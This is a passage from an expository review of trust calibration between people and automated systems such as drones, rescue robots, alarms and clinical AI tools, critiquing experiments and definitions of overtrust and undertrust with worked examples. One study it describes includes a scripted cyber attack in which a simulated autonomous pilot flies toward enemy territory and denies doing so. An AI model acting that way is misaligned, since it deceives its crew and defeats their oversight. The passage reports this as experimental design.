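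The model also becomes slow to change. After 90 successes and 10 failures, another failure lowers the navigator's trust by less than 0.02, compared with 0.12 in the table. This is sensible if the robot's reliability is constant, as Guo and Yang assume, but it is a problem if a software update or a change in the weather has made the old record irrelevant.

### What a good record leaves out

Someone who accurately remembers a machine's record may still know little about its weaknesses. Suppose a rescue robot has searched 100 rooms without a mistake. A robot that fails in 3 rooms out of 100 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of producing that record, so its operator can't be confident that the failure rate is much lower than 3 per cent. And if only five of the rooms were smoky, she knows almost nothing about how well it works in smoke, because a robot that fails in 45 per cent of smoky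 rooms would also have about a 5 per cent chance of searching all five without a mistake.

People partly make up for missing evidence by comparing the machine's output with what they can see. In *Trust in the Danger Zone*, participants rated their trust in a robot's threat assessments from 1 to 5. The average was about 4 when the assessment matched the visible danger and about 2.5 when it did not. This check is reasonable, but it leads people to distrust a robot in the cases where it is most useful. If a robot detects gas in a quiet room, its warning will look wrong to a firefighter who sees no sign of danger.

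A good record can also lead people to use a machine in riskier ways, which researchers call *behavioural adaptation*. War on the Rocks reports that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car ahead than drivers without them. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, led drivers to take risks such as looking at a phone. Later research found that the link between safety features and risk-taking is less simple than the economist Sam Peltzman first proposed. Where the effect occurs, the good record comes from a time when people used the machine more carefully, so it is weak evidence that the way they use it now is safe. In hands-free driving, for example, a driver may look away because nothing has gone wrong so far.

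### Complacency

In aviation, *complacency* means poor monitoring by someone who assumes without good reason that all is well. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested whether steady automation encourages it. Twenty-four adults used a simple flight simulator, where they kept a target centred with a joystick and balanced the fuel in two tanks by hand while automation monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. When the automation missed a malfunction, the participant had to notice and press a key within 10 seconds.

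Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For half the participants, the automation caught the same number in every block, either 14 (87.5 per cent) or 9 (56.25 per cent). For the other half, it switched between these two levels from block to block. There were 12 blocks over four sessions, and the automation stopped working completely in the last two blocks.

Participants whose automation varied in reliability soon caught more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions it missed. Those whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer, and although they improved after the automation stopped, they never reached the other group's level. Both groups had detected malfunctions equally well when they did all the work by hand, so skill does not explain the difference.

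It is doubtful that constant automation led people to overtrust it. Within the constant group, people whose automation caught 56 per cent of malfunctions monitored it no better than people whose automation caught 87.5 per cent. If trust in its reliability had caused the poor monitoring, people should have watched the less reliable automation more closely.

Workload is a better explanation. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 participants. The experimenters told participants that the automation was imperfect and needed supervision, but also that they should focus on the joystick and fuel tasks. After about 20 minutes, people monitored the automation less well when its reliability was constant than when it changed. This difference disappeared when watching the gauges was the only task, and people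 then detected failures very efficiently. A later experiment moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, but people still monitored poorly when reliability was constant, so the position of the gauges was not the cause.

Recent evidence also weakens the link between complacency and trust. An earlier study by Griffiths and others found that people took longer to resume manual control when they trusted the automation more than they usually did. Among those with high trust overall, each extra point of trust added 9.79 seconds. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a 2025 replication, found no effect of trust, but people who were more engaged in the task responded faster. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) describes how people who only supervise automation can lose the ability to predict its decisions.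 When it fails, they may not understand the problem even if they notice it.

### Automation bias

People can pay close attention to a machine and still make *automation bias* errors, because they accept its output instead of looking for evidence themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a simplified flight task. Some had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses, and the others had only the gauges. Those with the aid knew that it was imperfect and that the gauges were always right.

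Students using the aid caught about 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it caught about 97 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, its users followed it about 65 per cent of the time. The missed events resemble complacency, since the students may not have been looking. Following a wrong recommendation is harder to explain as complacency, because the students had read the recommendation and only needed to look at the gauges to reject it.

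They were students in a laboratory, with little to lose. Professionals have more reason to check the machine, but they are also busier. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants sorted shapes with or without an automated hint. They were more likely to seek help on difficult items, and the help influenced them more on those items. Correct hints made them process information more efficiently than wrong ones did.

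Relying on a machine in hard cases makes sense if it handles them well, but often it does not. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), which studied advice on steering a ship past another vessel, made the advice wrong more often on difficult trials because this seemed plausible for real automation. If this is right, people depend on a machine most where it is least reliable and where they are least able to spot its mistakes.

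### False alarms

False alarms tend to make people trust a machine too little, and even a good detector can produce many of them if the danger is rare. Suppose a gas sensor detects 99 per cent of leaks and sounds a false alarm in 5 per cent of safe rooms. If 10 rooms in 1,000 have a leak, the sensor produces about 10 true alarms and 50 false ones. A firefighter may call it unreliable because only one alarm in six is true, while an engineer calls it reliable because it is right about roughly 95 per cent of rooms.

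People adjust quite precisely to how reliable an alarm is. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, had students respond to alarms while doing another task. Depending on the group, 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students responded at a rate that roughly matched the percentage of true alarms, and the rest tended to respond to all or none.

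This habit, called *probability matching*, looks like calibration but leads to poor decisions. A firefighter who responded to one gas alarm in six, with no way to tell which were true, would ignore on average more than eight of the ten real leaks. If missing a leak is much worse than checking a safe room, she should respond to every alarm, even though she expects most to be false. She can therefore trust the alarm the right amount and still make poor decisions about when to rely on it.

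Outside the laboratory, people often have other evidence about whether an alert is true. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined real warnings that two aircraft might come too close. They found little sign that frequent false alerts led controllers to ignore true ones. Controllers can see the aircraft on their radar screens, so they do not have to judge an alert only by how reliable past alerts were. The firefighter with the gas sensor can check its reading only by entering the room.

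### Failures nobody notices

People can learn from experience how much to trust a machine only if they find out when it was wrong. False alarms usually become obvious once somebody investigates, but a missed victim in a room marked as clear may never be discovered. Guo and Yang assume that the result of each task is known at once, but they also give an example where it is not. A home robot reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment, and the person discovers only at the doctor's office that it has been moved.

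Undiscovered failures can turn undertrust into overtrust. Suppose a navigator gives a failure two and a half times the weight of a success, and her robot is right 80 per cent of the time. If she learns of every failure, her trust settles at 0.62, well below the robot's reliability. If she discovers only a quarter of the failures and counts the rest as successes, the robot appears 95 per cent reliable and her trust settles at 0.88, above its true reliability.

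Operators who supervise several machines may also fail to learn which one is at fault. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, had 161 students supervise four simulated drones whose software labelled vehicles in photographs as friendly or enemy. The students could look at each photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking. In some groups, one drone was right only 70 per cent of the time, while the other three were always right. Students who received neither accuracy figures nor feedback trusted all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often.

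Other students learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every response. They were much better at trusting the faulty drone less than the good ones, but they performed only slightly better. Shaw gave them both kinds of information together, so the experiment cannot show which one helped. In the field, an operator may have neither and rely on her own checks to find errors. If a run of apparent successes leads her to check less, she will find fewer errors, and her trust can keep rising even though the drone is no more reliable.

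## How is miscalibrated trust measured, and when does it cost anything?

To tell whether someone's trust in a machine is miscalibrated, researchers must measure both the trust and the machine's reliability, then compare them. They must also know how well the person would do the task without the machine before they can tell whether the error hurts performance.

### Questionnaires

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found thirty measures of trust, ranging from questionnaires to brain scans. Researchers most often used a scale they had made up themselves, typically a single question about how much the person trusts the system. Such questions are quick to answer, but two studies that word them differently may not measure the same thing.

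Kristin Schaefer published a more systematic scale for robots in 2016. Its 40 items, or 14 in the short form, ask what percentage of the time a robot will have traits such as being dependable, reliable or unresponsive. The answers are combined into a trust score from 0 to 100 per cent. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), Schaefer's paper does not define trust and identifies only 11 of the 14 short-form items, so two teams using the short form may be asking different questions. Webb and Hunt add that people interpret the words in trust questionnaires differently and find some questions ambiguous.

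Schaefer's score measures more than reliability. The full scale also asks what percentage of the time the robot will be friendly and pleasant. Suppose a navigator expects a drone to be reliable 90 per cent of the time and friendly 30 per cent of the time, so that her average for those two items is 60. If the drone completes 90 per cent of its tasks, subtracting her average from that rate would suggest that she undertrusts it by 30 points, although she is exactly right about its reliability. Even her answer about reliability is hard to compare with a success rate, because a drone can work properly for 90 per cent of a flight and still miss half its targets.

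Some researchers measure miscalibrated trust by subtraction. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a system for testing trust calibration, subtracts an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust and classifies any gap above a set threshold as overtrust or undertrust. The subtraction makes sense only if the two estimates measure the same thing in the same units.

Other researchers label trust as excessive without measuring how well the machine performs. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, showed people a short video about facial recognition, used either by police (711 people) or for payments (227 people). Participants rated nine statements from 1 to 5 and then described their trust in words. The researchers used these descriptions to derive a guide in which an average of 2.30 or less suggests undertrust and 3.61 or more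 suggests overtrust. The overtrust threshold comes from people who said they trusted the technology completely. But a score of 3.7 could be overtrust if a payment system is poor and undertrust if it is excellent. Beltrão and colleagues reasonably describe the ranges as a starting point that needs interpretation in context, but the word "overtrust" suggests that the study compared people's trust with the system's performance, which it did not.

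Researchers can bring measures of trust and reliability closer to a shared scale by asking people how many of the next 100 tasks the machine will complete correctly. The answer is in the same units as reliability, but it measures only what people believe about the machine's performance, and they do not always act on that belief. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites an experiment in which participants' estimates of a decision aid's reliability did not match how much they used it.

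Timing also makes trust hard to measure. A questionnaire after the mission relies on memory, and one during the mission interrupts the work, so Webb and Hunt leave pop-up surveys out of their plans for real rescue missions. Some experiments instead have participants press a button to report whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same, which is quicker. This shows the direction of change but not the level of trust, so researchers can't compare it with a reliability figure.

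The machine's reliability can be just as hard to establish. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, describes a display for pilots of aircraft that dogfight under automatic control. The display included an estimate of the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, which was difficult to compute and would be useful only if it was reliable. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* asked participants whether their trust matched the system's performance, without measuring that performance, and people who overtrust a system would presumably say yes.

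### Behaviour, gaze and movement

Behaviour is easier to record than attitudes and does not depend on what people say about themselves. Kohn and colleagues regard delegating a task to a machine as a strong sign of trust if the person could have done the task herself. Researchers usually interpret overriding the machine or checking its work as a sign of low trust.

Delegating to a machine, checking it and taking over from it all have causes other than the operator's level of trust. An operator may delegate to a machine she doubts because she is busy, or check one she trusts because she is bored. Some people dislike switching between manual and automatic control, so they keep using a machine for longer than their trust in it would suggest. People may also do a task themselves because the stakes are high.

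A yes-or-no choice also does not show how much someone trusts the machine. In the online rescue game that Perkins and colleagues ran, players chose in each of ten rounds whether to add the robot's map to the team's results or discard it. They chose before seeing what the robot had found, so they had to judge it by its earlier performance. The trust score for each round was the percentage of players who accepted the map. But players would accept it whether they were certain the robot would help or thought it only slightly more likely to help than to harm. A score of 60 per cent therefore does not mean that any player expected the robot to be right 60 per cent of the time.

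Comparing how often people accept a machine's advice with how often it is right can even make bad decisions look like appropriate trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes a study by Wang and Pynadath, who considered trust in a robot appropriate when both the questionnaire result and the share of decisions that followed its advice matched its reliability. Suppose a robot is right 70 per cent of the time about which of two doors is safe, and its user has no other information. If she always follows it, she is right 70 per cent of the time. If she follows it at random 70 per cent of the time, her acceptance rate matches its reliability, but she is right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). This is the same probability matching that led students to ignore true alarms.

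A person who agrees with a machine may not be relying on it, since she might have made the same choice without it. Researchers can distinguish agreement from reliance by recording her answer before and after she receives advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares several ways of classifying the results. In one, switching from a wrong answer to the machine's right one counts as correct reliance on AI, while keeping a right answer despite wrong advice counts as correct self-reliance. Cases where the person was right from the start and the machine agreed are excluded, because the advice changed nothing. Recording a first answer works well when people are sorting photographs, but an air-defence crew with a minute to act has no time to do it.

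Eye trackers can measure how often and for how long an operator looks at the part of a screen that shows what the machine is doing. People who trust a machine more tend to watch it less. Kohn and colleagues recommend eye tracking for tasks in which the machine has its own area of the display. But the measurements do not show why someone looked away. An overloaded pilot, for example, may neglect a drone she distrusts. Webb and Hunt say that a long look can accompany either security or uncertainty.

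When robots share a space with people, trust can be measured through movement. In the Bristol experiment with two wheeled robots, an ultrasound system tracked everyone's position across about 200 square metres, and participants filled in Schaefer's questionnaire before and after. Webb and Hunt report that the change in trust correlated with how closely a participant's movements were synchronised with those of the robot they used most. A robot could monitor this synchrony during a mission without interrupting anyone. But there were only 22 participants, and some of the synchrony may have arisen because the blue robot happened to take the same route as most of them.

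People may feel less stress when they work with a machine they trust, and stress affects heart rate and sweating. Danger and effort also affect both, so Kohn and colleagues advise against using them as the main measure of trust. For studies that infer trust from behaviour, they recommend adding a questionnaire to help separate trust from other causes of that behaviour, such as workload.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that studies measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, so a finding about "calibrated trust" may show only that participants made good choices about when to rely on the system, not what they believed about it.

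### Two definitions of overtrust

Perkins and colleagues define overtrust by comparing the machine's reliability with the person's estimate of it, which they treat as her trust:

overtrust: trust > machine's reliability

undertrust: trust < machine's reliability

They took this definition from earlier work by Okamura and Yamada, who also proposed another. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, wanted to detect miscalibrated trust from behaviour, because a person's estimate is difficult to measure directly. They therefore added the person's own probability of success. Taylor presents their definition in a slightly simpler form:

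overtrust: trust > person's success rate > machine's reliability

undertrust: trust < person's success rate < machine's reliability

Under this comparative definition, overtrust means believing that the machine is better at the task when the person is better. Perkins's definition covers all these cases and others.

Suppose an inspector has 200 tasks, each of which she can do herself or give to a drone. She succeeds 80 per cent of the time and knows it, the drone succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and she gives each task to whichever she expects to do better. If she expects the drone to succeed 90 per cent of the time, she delegates everything. The drone then fails 60 times where she would have failed 40 times, so her overtrust causes 20 extra failures. If she expects it to succeed 75 per cent of the time, she still overestimates the drone but does the work herself, so her overtrust causes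 no extra failures.

Undertrust works the same way. Suppose an update raises the drone's reliability to 95 per cent while the inspector's trust stays at 75 per cent. She keeps doing the tasks herself and fails 40 times, when the drone would have failed 10 times, so disuse causes 30 extra failures. If her trust were 85 per cent, she would still underestimate the drone, but she would use it.

| Drone's reliability | Inspector's trust | Perkins's definition | Taylor's definition | Who does the work | Extra failures in 200 tasks |
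|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | Overtrust | Overtrust | Drone | 20 |
| 70% | 75% | Overtrust | Neither | Inspector | 0 |
| 95% | 75% | Undertrust | Undertrust | Inspector | 30 |
| 95% | 85% | Undertrust | Neither | Drone | 0 |

Only Taylor's definition separates the errors in trust that cause extra failures from those that do not. In this model, extra failures occur only when the worse performer does the work, and their number is the number of tasks multiplied by the difference between the two success rates. The size of the error in trust does not affect this number, so with the 70 per cent drone, trust of 81 per cent causes as many extra failures as trust of 100 per cent, because the inspector delegates in both cases. A training course that lowered her trust from 100 to 85 per cent would look like a success on a questionnaire but prevent no failures, while one that lowered it from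 81 to 79 per cent would prevent 20 because she would stop delegating.

The model also shows that poor calibration does not always reduce performance, even over many occasions. Part of the claim by Perkins and colleagues that it means low performance "at a minimum" is therefore false under their own definition. The inspector whose trust is 75 per cent overtrusts the 70 per cent drone, but her performance would be no worse for it over 200 tasks or 200,000, as long as both success rates stayed the same.

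### When people misjudge themselves

Taylor's version uses one number for both a person's actual success rate and the rate she believes she has. Okamura and Yamada use separate numbers, which matters when someone is overconfident. Suppose the inspector succeeds 80 per cent of the time but believes she succeeds 95 per cent of the time, while the drone succeeds 90 per cent of the time and she expects 92 per cent. Because she believes she is more reliable than the drone, she does all 200 tasks herself and fails 40 times, when the drone would have failed 20 times.

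Taylor's formula does not detect this loss, because her trust is higher than her actual success rate. Okamura and Yamada's formula detects it by comparing her trust with her self-confidence, but classifies the case as undertrust even though she slightly overestimates the drone. She misjudged her own ability, and that mistake led to the 20 failures. It is clearer to call her choice disuse and keep "overtrust" and "undertrust" for beliefs about the machine.

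Okamura and Yamada tested their approach with an online game in which people flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could use the drone's automatic inspection or check the picture themselves. Of 194 participants, 116 completed enough of the route to be included in the results. The automatic inspection was 90 per cent reliable in good weather, but after the sixth checkpoint a thunderstorm began and reliability fell to 50 per cent. When participants checked the pictures themselves, they were right about 81 per cent of the time in good weather and 86 per cent in bad.

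Some groups received warnings when they seemed to be overtrusting the drone. A comparison group of 28 people received none, although an on-screen indicator showed all groups that reliability had fallen. This group inspected 15 per cent of checkpoints by hand in good weather and 22 per cent in bad, not a significant increase. Inspecting 22 per cent by hand with 86 per cent accuracy and leaving the rest to a drone with 50 per cent accuracy should give correct answers about 58 per cent of the time, close to the 60 per cent the group achieved. This suggests that inspecting everything by hand would have produced about 26 more correct answers per 100 checkpoints.

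Misplaced trust may not explain the whole loss, because the time limit also gave participants a reason to use a drone they doubted. They had 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints. Okamura and Yamada expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds, a manual one 15 seconds, and the flight between checkpoints another 10, so 22 manual inspections would have taken 550 seconds. Participants had time for about 14 if they did the rest automatically, which was enough to inspect most of the stormy section by hand. Hurry cannot be the only explanation, because the groups that received warnings switched to manual inspection more often under the same time limit. But a method that infers trust from choices cannot show how much of the comparison group's behaviour was overtrust and how much was haste.

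### Why a correct average is not enough

So far the inspector has used one success rate for all her tasks, but most machines do better in some conditions than in others. Suppose a machine has 1,000 tasks, of which 950 are ordinary and 50 are rare and difficult. It succeeds at 98 per cent of the ordinary tasks and 40 per cent of the rare ones. Its supervisor would succeed at 85 per cent of each kind.

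| Who does the work | Failures in ordinary tasks | Failures in rare tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine does everything | 19 | 30 | 49 |
| Person does everything | 142.5 | 7.5 | 150 |
| Machine does ordinary tasks, person does rare ones | 19 | 7.5 | 26.5 |

The machine's overall reliability is 95.1 per cent. Someone who expects that reliability on every task is perfectly calibrated on average, and she delegates everything because she would succeed only 85 per cent of the time herself. On average, she does not overtrust the machine under either definition, yet she has 22.5 more failures than she would if she took over the rare tasks. Applying Taylor's definition to the rare tasks alone reveals overtrust, because she expects 95 per cent success on them and the machine achieves 40 per cent.

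The supervisor's trust has poor resolution, and according to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), changing people's average trust does not solve that problem. Much research nevertheless measures trust with a single general rating, which could not reveal her mistake. To detect it, a researcher would need separate ratings, or separate records of her choices, for ordinary and rare tasks.

She also has to take over the right tasks, not just the right number. If she took over 50 tasks at random, she would rely on the machine just as often as someone who took over the 50 rare ones. But most of her 50 would be ordinary tasks that the machine does better, and she would have about 54 failures, more than if she had delegated everything. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between the loss from relying on the machine too often or too rarely and the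 loss from failing to tell when its advice is good. Here the number of takeovers is right, so the whole difference between 54 failures and 26.5 comes from choosing the wrong tasks.

She does not have to recognise the rare tasks perfectly. Taking over a rare task prevents 0.45 failures on average (85 minus 40 per cent), while taking over an ordinary one by mistake adds 0.13 (98 minus 85 per cent). Taking over reduces failures overall if at least one in four of the tasks she takes over is rare. At one in five, it causes more failures than it prevents. A rough sense of when the machine struggles can help her more than knowing its exact overall success rate.

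### When a failure becomes an injury

Counting failures does not show how many people get hurt. When a person supervises a machine, an injury typically requires three things to happen together: the machine fails dangerously, the person misses the failure or notices it too late, and no barrier, such as a guard or automatic brake, stops the harm. The expected number of injuries is then:

injuries = tasks × chance of dangerous failure × chance the person misses it × chance no barrier stops it

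Suppose a machine fails dangerously in 20 of 1,000 tasks, its supervisor misses one failure in ten, and the barrier fails one time in ten. The expected injury rate is then 0.2 per 1,000 tasks. If overtrust makes the supervisor watch less closely and miss twice as many failures, the rate doubles to 0.4. With a perfect barrier, the same overtrust would cause no injuries. Overtrust can also increase dangerous failures if it leads her to use the machine in harder conditions.

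Undertrust can injure people even when the machine works correctly. If a robot detects gas in a building and warns a firefighter, who ignores the warning, the gas can cause harm that heeding the warning would have prevented.

An injury does not prove that trust was miscalibrated. In the example with 1,000 tasks, giving the ordinary ones to the machine is the right choice, but the machine still fails 19 times, and one of those failures could hurt someone. The choice with the fewest failures also does not always cause the least harm, because some failures do more damage than others.

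### Checking, workload and linked failures

The inspector in the model either does a task or delegates it, but real operators can also delegate a task and check the result. If the 70 per cent drone does all 200 tasks and she catches and corrects half its mistakes, 30 failures remain, compared with 40 if she did every task herself. But if each check takes 20 seconds, checking all 200 tasks takes more than an hour. The model doesn't include a value for her time, so it can't be used to judge whether the improvement is worth it.

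Miscalibrated trust can also lead people to make unnecessary checks, even when it causes no failures. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) returns to the experiment in which students supervised four simulated drones. Students who knew that one drone was faulty also checked the three perfect drones more often than students who knew that all four were perfect. Their distrust spread from the faulty drone to the others. A count of failures would not include these unnecessary checks, but they used time a real operator might have needed elsewhere.

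Workload can make a person worse at a task, so her success rate has to be measured under realistic conditions. An inspector who succeeds 80 per cent of the time when she has nothing else to do may succeed only 65 per cent of the time while supervising three drones. She would then be right to rely on a fourth drone that succeeds 70 per cent of the time.

To account for other reasons to delegate, such as freeing the person for more important work, Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying the person's success rate by a coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.8, an 80 per cent success rate counts as 64 per cent, so delegating to the drone, which succeeds 70 per cent of the time, no longer counts as overtrust. They propose setting the coefficient by experiment. This is essential because someone choosing it after an accident could make the same decision look sensible or reckless.

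The most serious omission is linked failures, because the conditions that make a machine fail often make the task harder for people too. The example with 1,000 tasks assumes that the person does equally well on ordinary and rare tasks, which makes her a good backup. If smoke reduces her success on the rare tasks to 40 per cent, the team has 49 failures whether she or the machine does those tasks.

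The injury calculation has the same weakness. Multiplying the overall chances is correct only if the person and the barrier are no more likely to fail when the machine fails dangerously. Suppose all 20 dangerous failures happen in fog, where the supervisor misses half of them and the barrier's sensors fail half the time. Expected injuries then rise from 0.2 to 5 per 1,000 tasks, even though the machine fails no more often.

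## How much performance do teams lose?

Nobody has produced a general figure for how much performance teams lose through miscalibrated trust. To calculate one, researchers would have to compare teams with the same people, machine and task but different levels of trust. In most experiments, they instead make the machine fail or give bad advice, then measure how performance changes and sometimes how much people trust the machine. They have found large losses when people follow wrong advice, but much less evidence that trust was the reason.

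### Drone crews with a hidden human pilot

In *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2021) used the same simulated drone missions as Cooke and colleagues, but replaced the software pilot with a trained experimenter in another room, who followed a script and used a restricted vocabulary. Each of the 22 crews also had two participants, a navigator and a photographer, who believed that the pilot was a program. This design, called a *Wizard of Oz* experiment, gives every crew much the same pilot and lets the experimenters choose when that pilot fails.

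Each crew flew ten missions over two long sessions, one or two weeks apart. From the second mission on, the experimenters introduced two failures per mission. In an *automation failure*, a display stopped working properly for one target, and the crew had to exchange the missing information by chat. In an *autonomy failure*, the pilot misunderstood messages or passed on wrong information, and the other two crew members had to keep sending the correct details until the pilot got it right. The crew had about 400 seconds to recover and take a good photograph. The last mission also included a simulated cyber attack, in which the pilot headed for enemy territory and denied doing so.

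McNeese, Demir and colleagues report in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* that crews overcame 65 per cent of the automation failures and 64 per cent of the autonomy failures, but that only 41 per cent of crews dealt with the cyber attack. The participants in the two papers match in number, age and sex, so both papers seem to analyse the same experiment, and any agreement between them does not count as a replication.

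Participants filled in a 25-question trust questionnaire after the fourth and tenth missions, and their trust in the pilot fell between the two. People with moderate trust tended to belong to the crews that recovered from the most autonomy failures, and trust accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in recovery. Trust in the pilot did not predict recovery from display failures, which makes sense because the pilot had not caused them. The crew's pattern of messages predicted recovery from autonomy failures better than trust did, accounting for 28 per cent of the variation.

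Demir and colleagues take the result as support for calibrated trust, "neither too much nor too little". But "moderate" here means close to the average participant, and nobody compared that average with the pilot's reliability. The pilot had one planned failure among the 11 or 12 targets in a mission, so it behaved properly on roughly nine targets in ten, and a well-calibrated navigator should have trusted it a good deal. Participants also answered the questions after the missions, when they already knew how well their crew had recovered. The analysis treats more than 80 sets of answers as independent, although they came from only 22 crews and both members of a crew shared the same recovery score, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

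McNeese and colleagues divided the crews into low, medium and high performers, leaving out two that scored well but overcame few failures. They report that low performers trusted the pilot less, but this difference came from one question, about whether participants would tell the pilot about their own mistakes. Low performers averaged 3.31 out of 5 on that question, medium performers 4.35 and high performers 3.79, and only the gap between low and medium was statistically significant. Averaged over all the questions, trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The paper also defines 5 as "strongly disagree" in one place and "strongly agree" in another, so it is unclear whether low performers trusted the pilot less or more.

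Low performers seemed to distrust their human colleagues as well. They averaged 4.00 when asked whether they wished they had a good way to keep an eye on the other person, compared with 2.50 among high performers. Poor results could explain both kinds of distrust. Crews saw their scores next to the average for earlier crews after every mission, so members of a struggling crew had reason to doubt all their teammates. McNeese and colleagues write that low trust causes performance problems, but they later leave the direction of cause and effect to future research. Experimenters could test it by changing trust directly, as researchers tried to do in a training experiment with thirty teams.

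In an earlier study by Grimm and others, which Demir and colleagues cite, trust in the autonomous team member declined in high-performing crews and stayed about the same in low-performing ones. If the high-performing crews were better at noticing failures, their falling trust may have been a sign of skill.

### Advice that people had time to check

In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) measured trust while people worked. Twenty-eight adults, 13 with aviation experience, used simulated drones to find tornado survivors in Houston and deliver water, food or medical supplies. Each person completed four 12-minute missions, two with four drones and two with eight. The system recommended routes, which alternated between good and poor every three minutes. A poor route might take a drone outside the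 search area or through smoke. Participants could accept or reject a recommendation with or without inspecting it first. They rated their trust in the recommendations from 1 to 5 and could change the rating at any time by pressing a key.

Trust was slightly higher when the advice was good, averaging 2.98 with good recommendations and 2.66 with poor ones during the first three minutes. Participants whose mission began with poor routes rejected more of the good routes later in that mission. The order of good and poor advice had no measurable effect on how many survivors people found or how many supplies they delivered, even though rejecting good routes looks like disuse. Trust ratings did not correlate meaningfully with performance either.

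This is probably largely because participants checked the recommendations. They inspected 81 per cent of the 841 sets before deciding, so their level of trust rarely determined the decision. They could also plan routes themselves. Even good recommendations had a drawback, because a drone that had moved since the system made its recommendation first had to fly back to where it had been. Rejecting a good route may therefore have reduced performance only slightly.

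The experiment also had only 28 participants. If each person contributes one average score, a sample that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.5 and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of trust. Despite the paper's title, Hartzler and colleagues varied the advice and the workload, but not people's calibration. Participants found 91 per cent of survivors with four drones and 83 per cent with eight, while their trust stayed about the same. The drop is hard to attribute to workload, because the missions with eight drones spread the same 20 survivors over almost twice the area.

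### When an imperfect aid is worse than none

The drone-crew and tornado experiments had no group that worked without the machine, so they cannot show whether it improved performance. *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) examined that question by combining 20 studies of alarms and other diagnostic aids. People performed better with more reliable aids, but when reliability was below about 70 per cent, they did worse on average than with no aid. Reliability mattered more when people had a heavy workload.

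An aid would not make people perform worse if they ignored it and ignoring it took no attention. The losses below 70 per cent reliability therefore suggest that people followed the aid when they should not have, or that dealing with it took attention they needed for the task. Only the first is misuse. Comparing reliability with performance cannot separate the two explanations or show how much anyone trusted the aid.

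The 70 per cent figure does not apply to every task either, because the break-even point depends on how well people perform without help. A drone that would make the skilled inspector's results worse could still help a beginner. Designers can therefore use a figure from laboratory tasks only as a rough guide to when automation starts to make results worse.

An aid that is well above the break-even point can still reduce performance when it fails. *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) analysed 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload. But when the automation failed, people who had been using more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. These losses were most likely when automation went beyond analysing information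 to selecting actions.

A designer who looks only at routine work will therefore see the benefit of more automation and miss much of the performance lost when it fails. Complacency is one possible reason for that loss, but people may also have lost track of the task or had too little practice at it. The 2025 replication on returning to manual control suggests that trust does not have to be involved.

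### Nurses with misleading advice

Joint Activity Testing measures how much an AI tool helps people when it is right and how much it harms their performance when it is wrong. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) developed the method at Ohio State University and describe it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*. Testers choose cases on which the AI performs well, moderately or badly, have people work through them with and without its help, and examine the results separately for each level of AI performance.

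In their latest study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases. They rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10, and performed well if they were more concerned about patients who had an emergency than about those who did not. The researchers compared four arrangements:

- no AI
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention
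- AI annotations on the patient's vital signs
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants performed 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. A loss of more than 100 per cent presumably means that participants rated safe patients as more concerning than those in danger. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker.

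The algorithm struggled with some cases that participants found easy without it. In principle, the two had complementary strengths, and people could have avoided the losses by relying on their own judgement in those cases. Morey and colleagues conclude that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. Their difficulty resembles the poor resolution of the supervisor who expected the same reliability on every task.

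However, Morey and colleagues report no trust scores, so we can only infer overtrust from the poor results. They also argue that participants made enough effort and did not consciously leave the decision to the AI. A percentage on a screen can influence someone's judgement even if she barely trusts its source, just as an asking price can affect what a buyer thinks a house is worth.

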